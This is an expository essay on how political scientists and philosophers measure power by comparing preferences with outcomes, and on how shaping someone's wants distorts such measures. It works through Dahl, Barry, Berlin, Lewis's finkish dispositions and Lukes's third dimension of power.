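# Endogenous preferences and the measurement of power: what happens when one agent shapes what others want

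## What does it mean to measure power by preferences and outcomes?

In political science and social theory, power usually means the ability to bring things about, often through other people. Scholars have never agreed on a more exact definition or on how to measure it. Many definitions say that a person has power to the extent that events go the way that person prefers, or would go that way if the person preferred it. These definitions suit measurement because a researcher can record what someone wanted and compare it with what happened. But if somebody else can change what a person wants, that person's wants may match events for reasons unrelated to their power.

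In this literature, a *preference* is a ranking of possibilities. Someone who prefers a new bridge to no bridge would pick the bridge if the choice were theirs alone. An *outcome* is the state of affairs being ranked, such as the bridge being built. A preference is *endogenous* when the process or agent under assessment changes it. In a study comparing the power of residents with that of a construction firm, a resident's preference for the bridge is endogenous if the firm's advertising led to it, but not if it came from taking a job across the river. The same change of mind can be classified differently in a study that assesses a different agent or process.

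A *preference-tracking measure* is any measure that scores a person's power by how well outcomes follow that person's preferences. The definition that started the modern debate does not quite fit this description.

### From acts to preferences

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act in ways that B "would not otherwise do". *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) suggests that this may still be the standard definition. Dahl illustrated it by comparing a person on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right, as they were already doing, with a police officer who turns traffic off its usual course. The drivers do what both command, but only the officer has power over them, because the officer changes what they do.

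Dahl turned the idea into a number by comparing two probabilities. Let *p₁* be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and *p₂* the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power is

*M = p₁ − p₂*.

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so *M* is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. On this account, zero power means that the act and the response are statistically independent.

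Parietti objects that the verbal definition is circular, since "can" already means "has the power to". The formula doesn't contain "can". Parietti would answer that it gives a test for detecting power without defining what power is, but a test is most of what measurement needs.

The formula doesn't include A's preferences, and Dahl says explicitly that *M* does not depend on A's intent. He also allows for negative power. If a son goes swimming every time his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father has a strong effect on him, but it is the opposite of what he asked for. Dahl avoided equating power with causation because he thought that would bring unsolved philosophical problems into the definition. He required only that the act come before the response and that there be some "connection" between the two people, a word he left undefined.

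Measuring power from acts is difficult when people get their way by doing nothing. For example, a legislature may drop a bill because its members know the president opposes it and expect a veto. If the president has made no threat and given no speech, there is no act to put into *p₁*.

Jack Nagel's remedy, in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), was to start from the actor's preference rather than the act, and to accept the causal language that Dahl had avoided. For Nagel, power is a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The president's dislike of the bill caused it to fail, through what legislators expected, so by this definition the president had power over the outcome.

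The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, described the link between preferences and outcomes as a counterfactual, in terms of what would happen if the person wanted something else. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has not shown any power over the weather, because it would have rained even if the farmer had wanted a dry day.

Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, instead measures power by how far agents can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs, which emphasizes choice. But Nagel's and Goldman's definitions have the advantage of explaining why power is worth having, because power, as they define it, connects what a person wants to what the person gets.

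### Getting what you want without affecting it

A match between an agent's preferences and outcomes is not enough to show that the agent has power. Brian Barry made this point in his 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", which Lukes and Haglund quote at length in *Power and Luck* (2005). Barry defined *luck* as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you do try. The sum of the two is your overall chance of success. Power, by contrast, depends on how many unfavourable arrangements of other people's preferences you could overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer than Costa Rica's to those of the United States, Mexico will more often like what Washington does, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

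The distinction is clearest in a vote where everyone already agrees. Five committee members decide by majority whether to buy a building, and all five want it. The motion passes five to nothing, and each member gets what they wanted. If any one of them had voted no, it would still have passed, four to one. In Barry's terms, each member's luck is 1 and their decisiveness is 0.

No single member's ballot affected the outcome of this vote, but each member still has some power in general. A member's ballot would decide the matter whenever the other four split two against two, which they do in 6 of the 16 ways that four people can vote. Voting-power indices are built on counts of this sort.

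Voting theorists use "decisive" more strictly than Barry, who uses it for a gain in probability. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) defines a vote for a measure as decisive if the measure passes but would have failed had that voter voted against it. In the paper's main example, 2,000,001 white voters support white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters oppose it in a series of plebiscites. The white voters win every time, but none of them is ever decisive, because if one switched sides, white supremacy would still win by 2,000,000 to 1,000,001. On Barry's account, an individual black voter is unlucky but has no less power than an individual white voter.

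Many people will object to that verdict about individuals. Ingham and Kolodny defend it, but they point to other possible grounds for complaint, including the oppressive policies and the power of the white majority as a group. Lukes and Haglund are more critical of the word "luck". They argue that a single match between someone's interests and events may be luck, but a match that recurs for the same people across many issues needs an explanation, and the explanation is often power. They add that powerful actors help to shape which interests people recognise as their own, an idea Lukes had made famous as the third dimension of power.

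*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) raises another challenge with the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. He gets what he wants without trying, so by Barry's definition he is lucky. Abizadeh thinks this is absurd, since every gangster who has to plead and bribe envies him.

Abizadeh seems right about the godfather, but that case does not show that the committee member had power. The godfather's henchmen would act differently if he wanted something different, whereas the committee would have bought the building even if this member had wanted something else. Barry's phrase "without trying" covers both people, though only the godfather's preferences affect the result.

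### Three ways to keep score

Preference-tracking measures come in three kinds, and they demand different amounts of information.

A *satisfaction measure* counts how often the outcome is the one the person wants. It requires data on what the person wants and what happens, but not on how the outcome came about. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) use such a measure to compare voting rules by the probability that a voter's top choice wins, which they call voting success. With equal voting weights, plurality rule does best. Other scholars have treated satisfaction as power. *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* discusses an index that scores a player by how close the outcome is to that player's ideal policy, with a score of one for a player who always gets the ideal. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, call this direct link between liking a result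 and having power over it problematic.

A *covariation measure* measures how closely outcomes and preferences vary together in observed cases. The simplest version replaces the act in Dahl's formula with a preference. The score is how often the outcome is yes when the person wants yes, minus how often it is yes when the person wants no. It can be calculated only if the person's preference changes across the observed cases, because if they always wanted yes, there is no second rate to subtract.

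A *dependence measure* compares the actual outcome with what the outcome would be if a person's preference were different. Goldman's test is one example, and the approach in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), which treats power as the sensitivity of an outcome to an individual player, is another. A record of past cases, however long, cannot supply this comparison by itself. The researcher also needs a model of how preferences produce outcomes, and the model must specify what stays fixed when one person's preference changes.

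A hypothetical example with three people shows how far the scores can diverge. The first is an ordinary member of the committee of five, which votes ten times and is unanimous each time, six times for yes and four times for no. The second chairs a similar committee in which only the chair's ballot counts. The third is a resident with no vote in a town where the council always votes yes, and agrees with the council on eight decisions out of ten.

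| Person | Satisfaction | Covariation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member, unanimous committee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair whose ballot alone counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resident without a vote | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Covariation improves on satisfaction because it removes the resident's spurious 0.8. But it still gives the ordinary member the maximum score, and only dependence distinguishes that member from the chair.

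### Observing a preference and setting one

The ordinary member's preference predicts the result perfectly and has no effect on it. A causal diagram makes it easier to see how both can be true. Such a diagram has a label for each factor and an arrow wherever changing one factor, with the others held still, can change the next. The basic diagram for power is a short chain:

preference → action → outcome

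The diagram for the committee must include the other members' ballots, which also have arrows into the outcome, and whatever makes the members agree. Suppose all five read the same briefing before each vote and adopt its recommendation. The briefing then has an arrow to each member's preference.

A researcher who *observes* that one member wants yes learns something about the briefing, and therefore about the other four ballots, which is why the observation predicts the outcome so well. *Setting* the preference is what writers on causation call an intervention. The researcher supposes that this member's preference is fixed at yes from outside, erases the arrow from the briefing to that preference, leaves the briefing as it was, and follows the remaining arrows to the outcome. The other four ballots and the result stay the same.

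In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *P*(outcome | wants yes) is the probability of the outcome given that we observe the person wanting yes, and *P*(outcome | *do*(wants yes)) is its probability when we set the person's preference to yes. A covariation measure uses the first probability, and a dependence measure uses the second.

Ingham and Kolodny give a good example of what goes wrong when covariation is confused with influence. Their Jones (not Dahl's) prays for rain on exactly the mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain is much more likely on days when he prays than on days when he doesn't, so his prayers and the rain covary strongly. But on any given morning, the chance of rain would be the same whatever he did.

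Ingham and Kolodny think the mistake is to reason backwards from the supposed change to a different past, as in "if he had not prayed, it would have been because the forecast was dry". In their political example, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody votes for it. Reasoning backwards, one could say that if a given worker had voted yes, it would have been because the boss had made no threat, so everyone would have voted yes and the union would have won. Ingham and Kolodny call it a cruel joke to conclude that each worker therefore had the power, together with the others, to bring in the union.

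A measure of power should, however, count forward effects, such as the effect of one person's vote on another's. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, a preliminary draft on voting power, consider three voters who decide by majority. A is an opinion leader whose vote B always copies, and C votes independently. All three vote no. If A switched to yes and the other votes stayed fixed, the motion would still fail. But A's vote influences B's, so B would also switch and the motion would pass. Beisbart and Bovens therefore give A a power of 1 on this occasion. They give B a power of 0 because B's switch would not change A's vote, and the motion would still fail.

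They also work out a looser case, in which A and B each vote yes half the time and B agrees with A nine times in ten. Averaged over all possible votes, with C equally likely to vote either way, A's power is 0.9. The same procedure gives B 0.5, since B can tip the result only when A and C disagree. This difference can't be inferred from the correlation between A's and B's votes, which is symmetrical.

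Beisbart and Bovens start the causal chain at the vote. Nagel and Goldman would start it one step earlier, at the preference. That also covers the godfather, whose wishes affect his henchmen's conduct without any action on his part.

### Where the preference comes from

Every score starts from a preference that already exists. Satisfaction and covariation measures take it from the data. A dependence measure sets it hypothetically, which removes all causal influences on it in the calculation, so the preference's origin does not affect the score. Napel and Widgrén write of players who act strategically "for whatever preferences they happen to be endowed with", a description that would fit most of this literature. Guzzini (1993) endorses a similar observation, that explanations modelled on the market presuppose that actors have preferences and that these stay constant.

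These approaches all assume that a preference comes from outside the relation being measured. Other people may oppose, outvote or ignore the preference, but they did not create it. This is often close enough to the truth, but an example Dahl gave in 1957, to make a point about the order of events, does not fit. The president of the XYZ Corporation announces new policies, and the top officials comply at once. It then turns out that the head of the sales department had already proposed all of these policies to the president.

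## How does shaping someone's wants empty the measure?

Suppose the head of sales had talked the XYZ president into those policies. The president would still score high on dependence, because the president's orders would still have determined what the other officials did. But the preference behind those orders would have come from the head of sales.

### Six cases

A town lets one resident, Rosa, choose whether the main square hosts a market (X) or a concert (Y) each month. She files a request, and the town office acts on it. If no one influences her, she wants a market in half the months and a concert in the other half. The mayor prefers markets and, in some versions of the story, is a *shaper*, someone who influences what another person wants.

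Rosa's satisfaction score is the share of months in which she gets what she wants:

*S = P(wants X) × P(X | wants X) + P(wants Y) × P(Y | wants Y)*.

Her dependence score is the difference that setting her want makes to the chance of a market:

*D = P(X | do(wants X)) − P(X | do(wants Y))*.

The covariation score has the same form as *D* but uses the wants that a researcher observes.

In case 1, the mayor does not intervene, and the office follows Rosa's request nine times in ten, whichever event she asks for. Her satisfaction is 0.9. The probability of a market is 0.9 if we set her want to a market, and 0.1, by mistake, if we set it to a concert. Her dependence score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

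In case 2, the office ignores her and holds a market every month. She wants a market half the time, so she is satisfied half the time. Her dependence score is 1 − 1 = 0.

In case 3, the office holds a market every month, as in case 2, but the mayor also sends Rosa a newsletter that leads her to want a market 98% of the time. Her dependence score stays at 0, but her satisfaction rises to 0.98, which is higher than in case 1, where she decided. A mayor who wanted Rosa to score well on this measure would do better to ignore her requests and shape her wants than to do what she asks.

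Case 4 combines the newsletter with an office that follows her requests nine times in ten. Satisfaction is 0.9 and dependence is 0.8, as in case 1. But the square has a market in 88.4% of months (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1), up from 50%.

Case 5 involves many towns, each with a resident like Rosa and a mayor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the mayor persuades the resident to want a market and orders the office to hold one. If it lands tails, the mayor does the same for a concert. The persuasion always works, so wants and events match perfectly across the towns and the covariation score is 1. In any single town, though, setting the resident's want to the other event would not change the coin or the mayor's order, so dependence is 0. The coin produces the match, as the briefing did for the five committee members who read it, but here the mayor has arranged the match on purpose.

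Case 6 starts like case 4, but a neighbour tells the mayor whenever Rosa begins to favour a concert, and the mayor always talks her out of it before she files her request. If a researcher makes Rosa want a concert and keeps her wanting it until she files, she requests a concert and probably gets one, so dependence is 0.8. If the researcher instead changes her want at the start of the month and then doesn't intervene again, the mayor changes it back and she requests a market. The chance of a market is 0.9 whichever want the researcher chose, so dependence is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

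| Case | Months with a market | Satisfaction | Covariation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obeyed, unshaped | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2. Ignored, unshaped | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Ignored and shaped | 100% | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Shaped but obeyed | 88.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5. Coin sets want and event | about 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Shaped, obeyed and corrected | 90% | 0.9 | none | 0.8 or 0 |

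(In case 6, the satisfaction score uses what Rosa wants when she files. There is no covariation score because she never files while wanting a concert.)

Setting the want exposes the cases in which Rosa or her counterparts get what they want without affecting the outcome, but it does not separate case 4 from case 1. The formula for *S* includes how often Rosa wants a market, so a shaper can raise *S* by changing that frequency. Because the formula for *D* leaves that frequency out, the mayor's newsletter cannot distort the dependence score in case 3, but the score also does not reveal the newsletter's influence in case 4.

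### False scores and vacuous ones

The 0.98 in case 3 is a correct count of how often Rosa gets what she wants, but it is a mistake to read it as her power over the square, because she has none. It is also a mistake to read the perfect covariation in the coin-tossing towns as power. Setting the want corrects both mistakes.

Case 4 is harder because the score of 0.8 is accurate. If Rosa wanted a concert, she would very probably get one, but the mayor has made sure that she hardly ever wants one. Logicians call a general statement vacuously true when nothing meets its condition. For example, "every pupil who failed must resit" is vacuously true in a year when all the pupils pass. If the newsletter worked every time, the claim about what happens when Rosa wants a concert would be vacuous in much the same way, and her dependence score would still be 0.8. The calculation is correct but lacks information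 about where the want came from, so a better method of calculation would not help.

Scoring the mayor as well recovers part of the missing information. Suppose a mayor who preferred concerts would have sent a newsletter that made Rosa want concerts 98% of the time. The chance of a market would then be 11.6% instead of 88.4%, which gives the mayor a dependence score of 0.768. In case 1 the mayor's score is 0, so the mayor's score distinguishes the two cases even though Rosa's doesn't. This only works if the researcher already suspects the mayor and can model what the mayor would otherwise have done.

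The measure gives the same numbers in case 4 whether Rosa changed her mind because of true information or because the newsletter was full of lies. Her score of 0.8 can be defended if the mayor only persuaded her, since she still decides. If a friend had told her truthfully how much the local traders depend on the market, and she had changed her mind as a result, few people would say that she had lost control of the square. To separate such cases from deception, a researcher also needs some way to tell which influences count against a person's control, which is difficult because every want has outside causes.

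### Becoming free by wanting less

Philosophers have long known a version of this problem about freedom. In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin rejected the definition of freedom as the ability to do what one wishes, which he took to be in effect John Stuart Mill's. Under that definition, a man who can do little of what he wishes could become free just by giving up the wishes, and a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had designed for them would have liberated them. Berlin said the same of a "hidden persuader" and his customers. The subjects might well feel free, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, felt freer than his master, but Berlin called what the tyrant had created the opposite of political freedom.

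Berlin suspects that the ideal of wanting less appeals to people most when they can do little in the outside world. He suggests that the Stoic version may have been connected to the fall of the independent Greek democracies, and he finds a similar retreat in the German states after the Thirty Years War. He allows that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he cannot see how it enlarges anyone's liberty. He compares it to a man locking himself indoors to escape an enemy. The man may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but he is hardly freer than if he had defeated the enemy.

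The definition Berlin attacked works like a satisfaction measure. It compares what people want with what they can have, and the result doesn't depend on which of the two changed. Berlin's tyrant belongs with the mayor in case 3.

The problem persists in formal work, where economists and philosophers have tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, often using the person's own preferences to decide which options matter. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who can become a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

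Costella applies a ranking that Puppe and Xu proposed in 2010. It compares two sets of options by pooling them, finding the person's favourites in the pool, and counting how many of those favourites each set contains. Bob's original favourite is "doctor", which the old set contains and the new set doesn't, so the old set offers more freedom. Once Bob has adapted, his favourite is "farmer", which both sets contain. Each set then contains one favourite, so by this ranking the ban no longer reduces Bob's freedom.

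Several writers have proposed replacing Bob's actual preferences with those it would be reasonable for him to hold. Costella points out that nobody has found a widely accepted definition of "reasonable". Binder's version avoids this problem by starting from Bob's own deeper values, but it requires Bob to know how the options rank under each value, and an outside observer would have trouble learning those rankings. Costella prefers to keep Bob's actual preferences and change what they are used for. Choosing a career expresses something about Bob only if he could have turned down others, so an option he would reject can still add to his freedom.

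The standard example in these debates is the contented slave, who wants only what the master allows. A dependence measure handles the usual version easily. The slave scores 0, however content, because the master would prevent the slave from leaving if the slave came to want to. But a master might be willing to release anyone who asked, and have raised one slave never to want to ask. That slave scores high, for the same reason as Rosa in case 4.

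### Taking preferences out of the definition

One response to Berlin is to leave preferences out of the definition of freedom. Ian Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) defends this "pure negative" view, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. Carter tests this by asking whether a person who tried their best would fail because of what others do. Berlin's tyrant therefore can't make his subjects freer by conditioning them not to want what he has made impossible, because they are still unfree to do it.

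Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in 2007 that this approach creates its own difficulties. Their central claim, according to Carter and Kramer's *How Changes in One's Preferences can Affect One's Freedom* (2008), is that pure negative theories must let a person's preferences help determine that person's freedom after all.

This could happen because the test depends on what would happen if the person tried, and people usually try to do things because they want to. Imagine a hostel where the porter locks the front door whenever a guest looks homesick. A contented guest who tried the door would get out, and is therefore free to leave. A homesick guest would find it locked, but could regain the freedom to leave by ceasing to want to go home. Berlin's problem recurs here even though the theory's definition of freedom does not mention wants.

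Carter and Kramer reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence on preferences. They regard direct dependence as unacceptable, and indirect dependence as unavoidable and harmless. The hostel seems to be a case of indirect dependence, because homesickness affects the guest's freedom only by causing the porter to lock the door. This is a good answer as far as the definition goes, but it doesn't make measurement easier. To learn whether the contented guest is secure in this freedom, a researcher still has to find out how the porter would react to wants the guest doesn't have. That matters to Dowding and van Hees, who say in their 2008 response, *Counterfactual success again*, that they aim for a conception of freedom that will eventually let them compare how free different groups within a society are, and how free whole societies are.

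The pure negative view is also of little help in case 4. Carter accepts that advertising and emotive propaganda change people's inclinations, but he denies that they make anyone unfree, because being disinclined to do something is different from being unable to do it. On his view, if someone convinces you that a door is locked when it isn't, you are still free to leave, because you would succeed if you tried. But if the door opens only to a 200-digit code that nobody will tell you, you are almost certainly unfree to leave in the next hour. Even brainwashing removes a freedom only when it makes an action psychologically impossible.

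On Carter's account, a bandit who demands your money or your life reduces your freedom, because you can still keep the money or walk away, but not both. A newsletter doesn't remove any combination of options. Nobody would stop Rosa from requesting a concert in case 4, so she is as free to request one as she was in case 1.

On Carter's account, the mayor has power over Rosa even though Rosa has lost no freedom. Carter uses a classification by the political theorist Mario Stoppino, who counts someone as exercising power when they change another person's conduct, through that person's will, to serve the power-holder's interests. This description of case 4 is coherent and fits the two dependence scores of 0.768 and 0.8. But leaving wants out of the definition does not show what is wrong with shaping them.

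### Wants that vanish when tested

The double answer in case 6 has a close parallel in the philosophy of dispositions. On the obvious analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A dependence measure treats Rosa's power over the square in the same way.

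The philosopher C. B. Martin found counterexamples to this analysis, and David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted them as decisive. A *finkish* disposition is one that would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell making it sturdy as soon as anything strikes it. Lewis thinks the glass must be as fragile as the others from the same production line, because it is just like them, but it would not break if struck. *Unfinkable dispositions* has a more everyday example, of someone who stands ready to douse a flammable object before it can catch fire.

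Lewis argues that breaking takes time, so the sorcerer can interrupt the process after it has begun. This answers the objection that the glass must either stay fragile for a moment after the blow, in which case it ought to break, or stop being fragile at the very instant of the blow, which would require a kind of instantaneous causation that we never see. Case 6 needs no magic because its process also takes time. Days may pass between Rosa's first thought of a concert and her request, so the mayor has plenty of time to visit her before she asks.

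Lewis repairs the analysis by adding a condition. We suppose that something strikes the glass and that the glass keeps the property that makes it fragile until the process is complete. The glass would then break, so it counts as fragile. Similarly, holding Rosa's new want in place until she files her request gives the score of 0.8.

Lewis also explains how both answers can be true. If the glass were struck, it would lose the property, but if it were struck and kept the property, it would break. Likewise, if Rosa came to want a concert, the mayor would talk her out of it, but if she came to want one and kept wanting it, she would probably get it. The two answers are consistent because the second adds the assumption that the property, or the want, lasts.

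The parallel is not exact, because the sorcerer changes the glass rather than the blow, while the mayor removes Rosa's new want, which corresponds to the blow, and leaves the office's procedures alone. The cases would be closer if the mayor, on hearing that Rosa wanted a concert, told the office to ignore her. To get 0.8 in that case, a researcher would have to hold the office's procedures fixed as well as her want. I doubt many people would accept that score, since the office would be ready to ignore every request the mayor disliked.

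Lewis calls the sorcerer's glass fragile because he thinks dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself and the laws of nature. His example is Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief, but Lewis attributes that danger to the brother rather than to Willie. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek agrees that the glass is fragile but, unlike Lewis, denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer is part of its surroundings and surroundings affect dispositions. He points out that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, while an identical match in a vacuum is not.

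Hájek's approach suits power better, whoever is right about glasses, because power depends heavily on other people. A mafia godfather's power consists largely of what his henchmen would do for him, and it would be strange to leave them out because they are not part of his body. If helpers count towards a person's power, people who stand ready to interfere should count against it. The score of 0 is then the better measure of Rosa's control in case 6, while 0.8 measures only the last step, from her settled want to the event in the square. The 0.8 is still useful because it shows that the office is working properly and that the interference comes earlier.

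Counting the surroundings does not lower Rosa's score in case 4, where the mayor sends the newsletter and then leaves her alone. If she changes her mind after reading it, she can request a concert and will probably get one. To detect the newsletter's effect, a researcher would have to ask how the event depends on what she wanted before the newsletter arrived.

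## How did Lukes bring preference-shaping into the study of power?

Political scientists encountered cases like Rosa's while arguing about who governed American cities. In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that a small elite held most of the power in the whole country, and the sociologist Floyd Hunter wrote the same about a single city. Dahl replied that neither had tested this claim against a series of actual decisions. He did so himself, and critics then attacked his tests. In 1974 the social theorist Steven Lukes argued in a short book that Dahl and the critics had both neglected the power to shape what people want. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints that text almost unaltered and adds two chapters that defend and correct it.

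### Three views of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s. For each decision, he recorded who proposed the measure that passed, who vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposal failed. He judged the people with the largest share of the successes to be the most influential. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

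This tally works much like a satisfaction measure, except that Dahl thought a fair test of elite rule needed decisions on which other groups opposed what the supposed elite wanted. This requirement stops a researcher from crediting people with results that everybody wanted. Lukes points out that it also makes the counterfactual easy, because if A and B want different things and A prevails, we can assume that B would have acted differently without A.

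Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping questions from coming to a decision. They later studied Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to keep black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. A tally of decisions on open issues would miss most of this, so Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances, including those that had never reached the political system. They thought a researcher who found no conflict, open or hidden, had to presume that people agreed. They added that whether this agreement was genuine might be a question for a philosopher.

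Lukes thought earlier accounts of power were incomplete. A can get B to do something B doesn't want to do, but A can also influence what B wants, through control of information, the mass media or children's upbringing. People may then accept their place because they can't imagine another, see it as natural or believe God ordained it. Lukes called this the *third dimension* of power, and labelled Dahl's view one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional.

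Baumann and Cramer (2017), in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, distinguish controlling an agenda from shaping preferences. If American delegates stop a NATO council from discussing a topic, the other members' opinions on it don't change. Threats don't change preferences either. A robber's victim hands over his wallet because he already preferred losing it to losing his life.

When preference-shaping succeeds, a researcher using Dahl's method finds no opponents for the powerful agent to defeat, and one using Bachrach and Baratz's method finds no grievance. Both methods would miss Rosa in case 4, who files her requests and has no complaints.

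Dahl acknowledged in *Who Governs?* that leaders shape preferences. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin finds it ironic that scholars call Dahl one-dimensional, since Dahl once showed how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin thinks the whole debate was about Dahl's methods of measurement and had little to do with his concept of power. That may be a fair defense of Dahl's concept, but the tally still can't detect a change in what people want.

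### What people would otherwise want

Lukes addressed this problem by comparing people's wants with their *real interests*, meaning what they would want if they could choose independently of the power in question. In 1974 he insisted that B, not A, must identify B's real interests, by choosing under "conditions of relative autonomy", for example through democratic participation. Where A's interests clash with B's real interests but B feels no grievance, Lukes called the conflict *latent*, and it would become open if B came to recognise those interests.

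The repair changes Rosa's score in case 4. Suppose that without the newsletter she would want a market in 50 of every 100 months and a concert in the other 50, and that the newsletter makes her want a market in 48 of those concert months. She still gets what she now wants 90% of the time, but she gets what she would have wanted without the newsletter only 51.6% of the time. If the office ignored her and always held a market, that second figure would be 50%. In case 1, where nobody influences her, both figures are 90%.

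We know what Rosa would have wanted only because we stipulated it in the example. In a real town, the researcher has to establish it indirectly. Lukes requires the researcher to have grounds for thinking that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and to identify the means by which A prevented this.

Evidence can come from a similar group of people who are not under the same power, or from the same people when that power weakens. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci mentions the enormous losses the Church suffered when the French Revolution broke its contact with believers, and Lukes adds the reactions of Czechs when their regime relaxed its control in 1968. In ordinary times, a researcher can watch what people do when they see a chance to leave a subordinate position.

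### Dirty air in Gary

Lukes's main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the town.

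Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation alone kept air pollution from becoming an issue for years, because people anticipated how the company would react. One campaigner recalled executives agreeing that pollution was terrible but never taking a position, which left the campaigners without anyone to fight. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Most of his correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40, and Lukes admits that they support the hypotheses only weakly.

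The comparison gives good reason to think that Gary could have acted sooner, since similar people in the neighbouring city did. It can't separate the effect of the company from that of the party organisation, because the two cities differed in both. Nor does it show that US Steel changed what anyone wanted. Gary's residents presumably disliked breathing dirty air all along, and the company's reputation kept them from pushing for action. Crenson suggests that local institutions can influence what people choose to care about, but Lukes places the study on the borderline between the second and third dimensions.

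Another problem is that Lukes assumes cleaner air would not have increased unemployment when he says the residents would have preferred not to be poisoned. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". If cleaner air did mean fewer jobs, a steelworker might put up with the smoke without anybody having shaped his wants. In 2005 Lukes answered with Keith Dowding's idea that the workers' best interest was to have both clean air and jobs, which would have required pollution controls across the United States so that no town lost work to another. That is probably true, but it changes the comparison, because the researcher now has to imagine different national laws as well as a weaker US Steel.

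### Miners and lower castes

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of an Appalachian mining valley, fits Lukes's purpose better. The miners had struggled against the mine owners and eventually acquiesced. Lukes and Haglund use the case to illustrate how power can accumulate. The side that wins open conflicts gains control of the agenda, and in time it can count on the other side to comply without visible conflict.

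Gaventa's case lets a researcher compare a community with its own past instead of having to find a matching town. The earlier struggles also make it hard to argue that the miners had always been content. But they don't prove that the miners' desires changed. People who have lost repeatedly may stop fighting because they expect to lose again, even though they still want the same things.

The Indian caste system looks like a harder case for Lukes, since outsiders have often assumed that the lower castes genuinely believe in it. Lukes cites the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who reported in 1952 that a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the priestly caste. The rules forbade this in theory, but it seems to have been common. Lukes concedes that people who rise within a hierarchy may still approve of it. Srinivas's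 evidence shows that many people did not accept their own place in the hierarchy, but it does not show that they rejected the hierarchy itself.

Lukes thought other evidence more telling. In one village, a study published in 1972 found that respect for age, the cohesion of castes and the importance of family status had all declined over five successive council elections. Members of the lowest castes, whom others called Untouchables, also left Hinduism in large numbers for religions that preached equality. Many people outside the caste order turned to Islam after the Muslim conquests of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and in 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism. (Caste divisions survived among Indian Christians and Muslims, as Lukes notes.)

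The conversions are good evidence that not everyone at the bottom was content. They are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed, who may have believed in the system or had too much to lose by leaving. They also don't show what the converts had wanted before they had a way out. Lukes calls all such evidence indirect and never conclusive.

### Who decides what people really want?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist on Dahl's side, warned in 1963 that if analysts may assign "real" interests to a class, they can accuse its members of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree. Nothing the members do can then prove the analysts wrong. Lukes answered in 1974 that claims about real interests are empirical hypotheses, which evidence can refute, and that the people concerned have the final word.

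The sociologist Ted Benton argued in 1981 that this still requires an observer to judge for the people concerned, because they can't tell us what they would choose in conditions that may never exist. The observer also has to decide which of countless imaginable conditions to use. That means deciding how much of A's power must disappear before B's stated preference counts as real, what to do if a third party, C, is also influencing B, and whether B with an entirely different upbringing would still be the same person.

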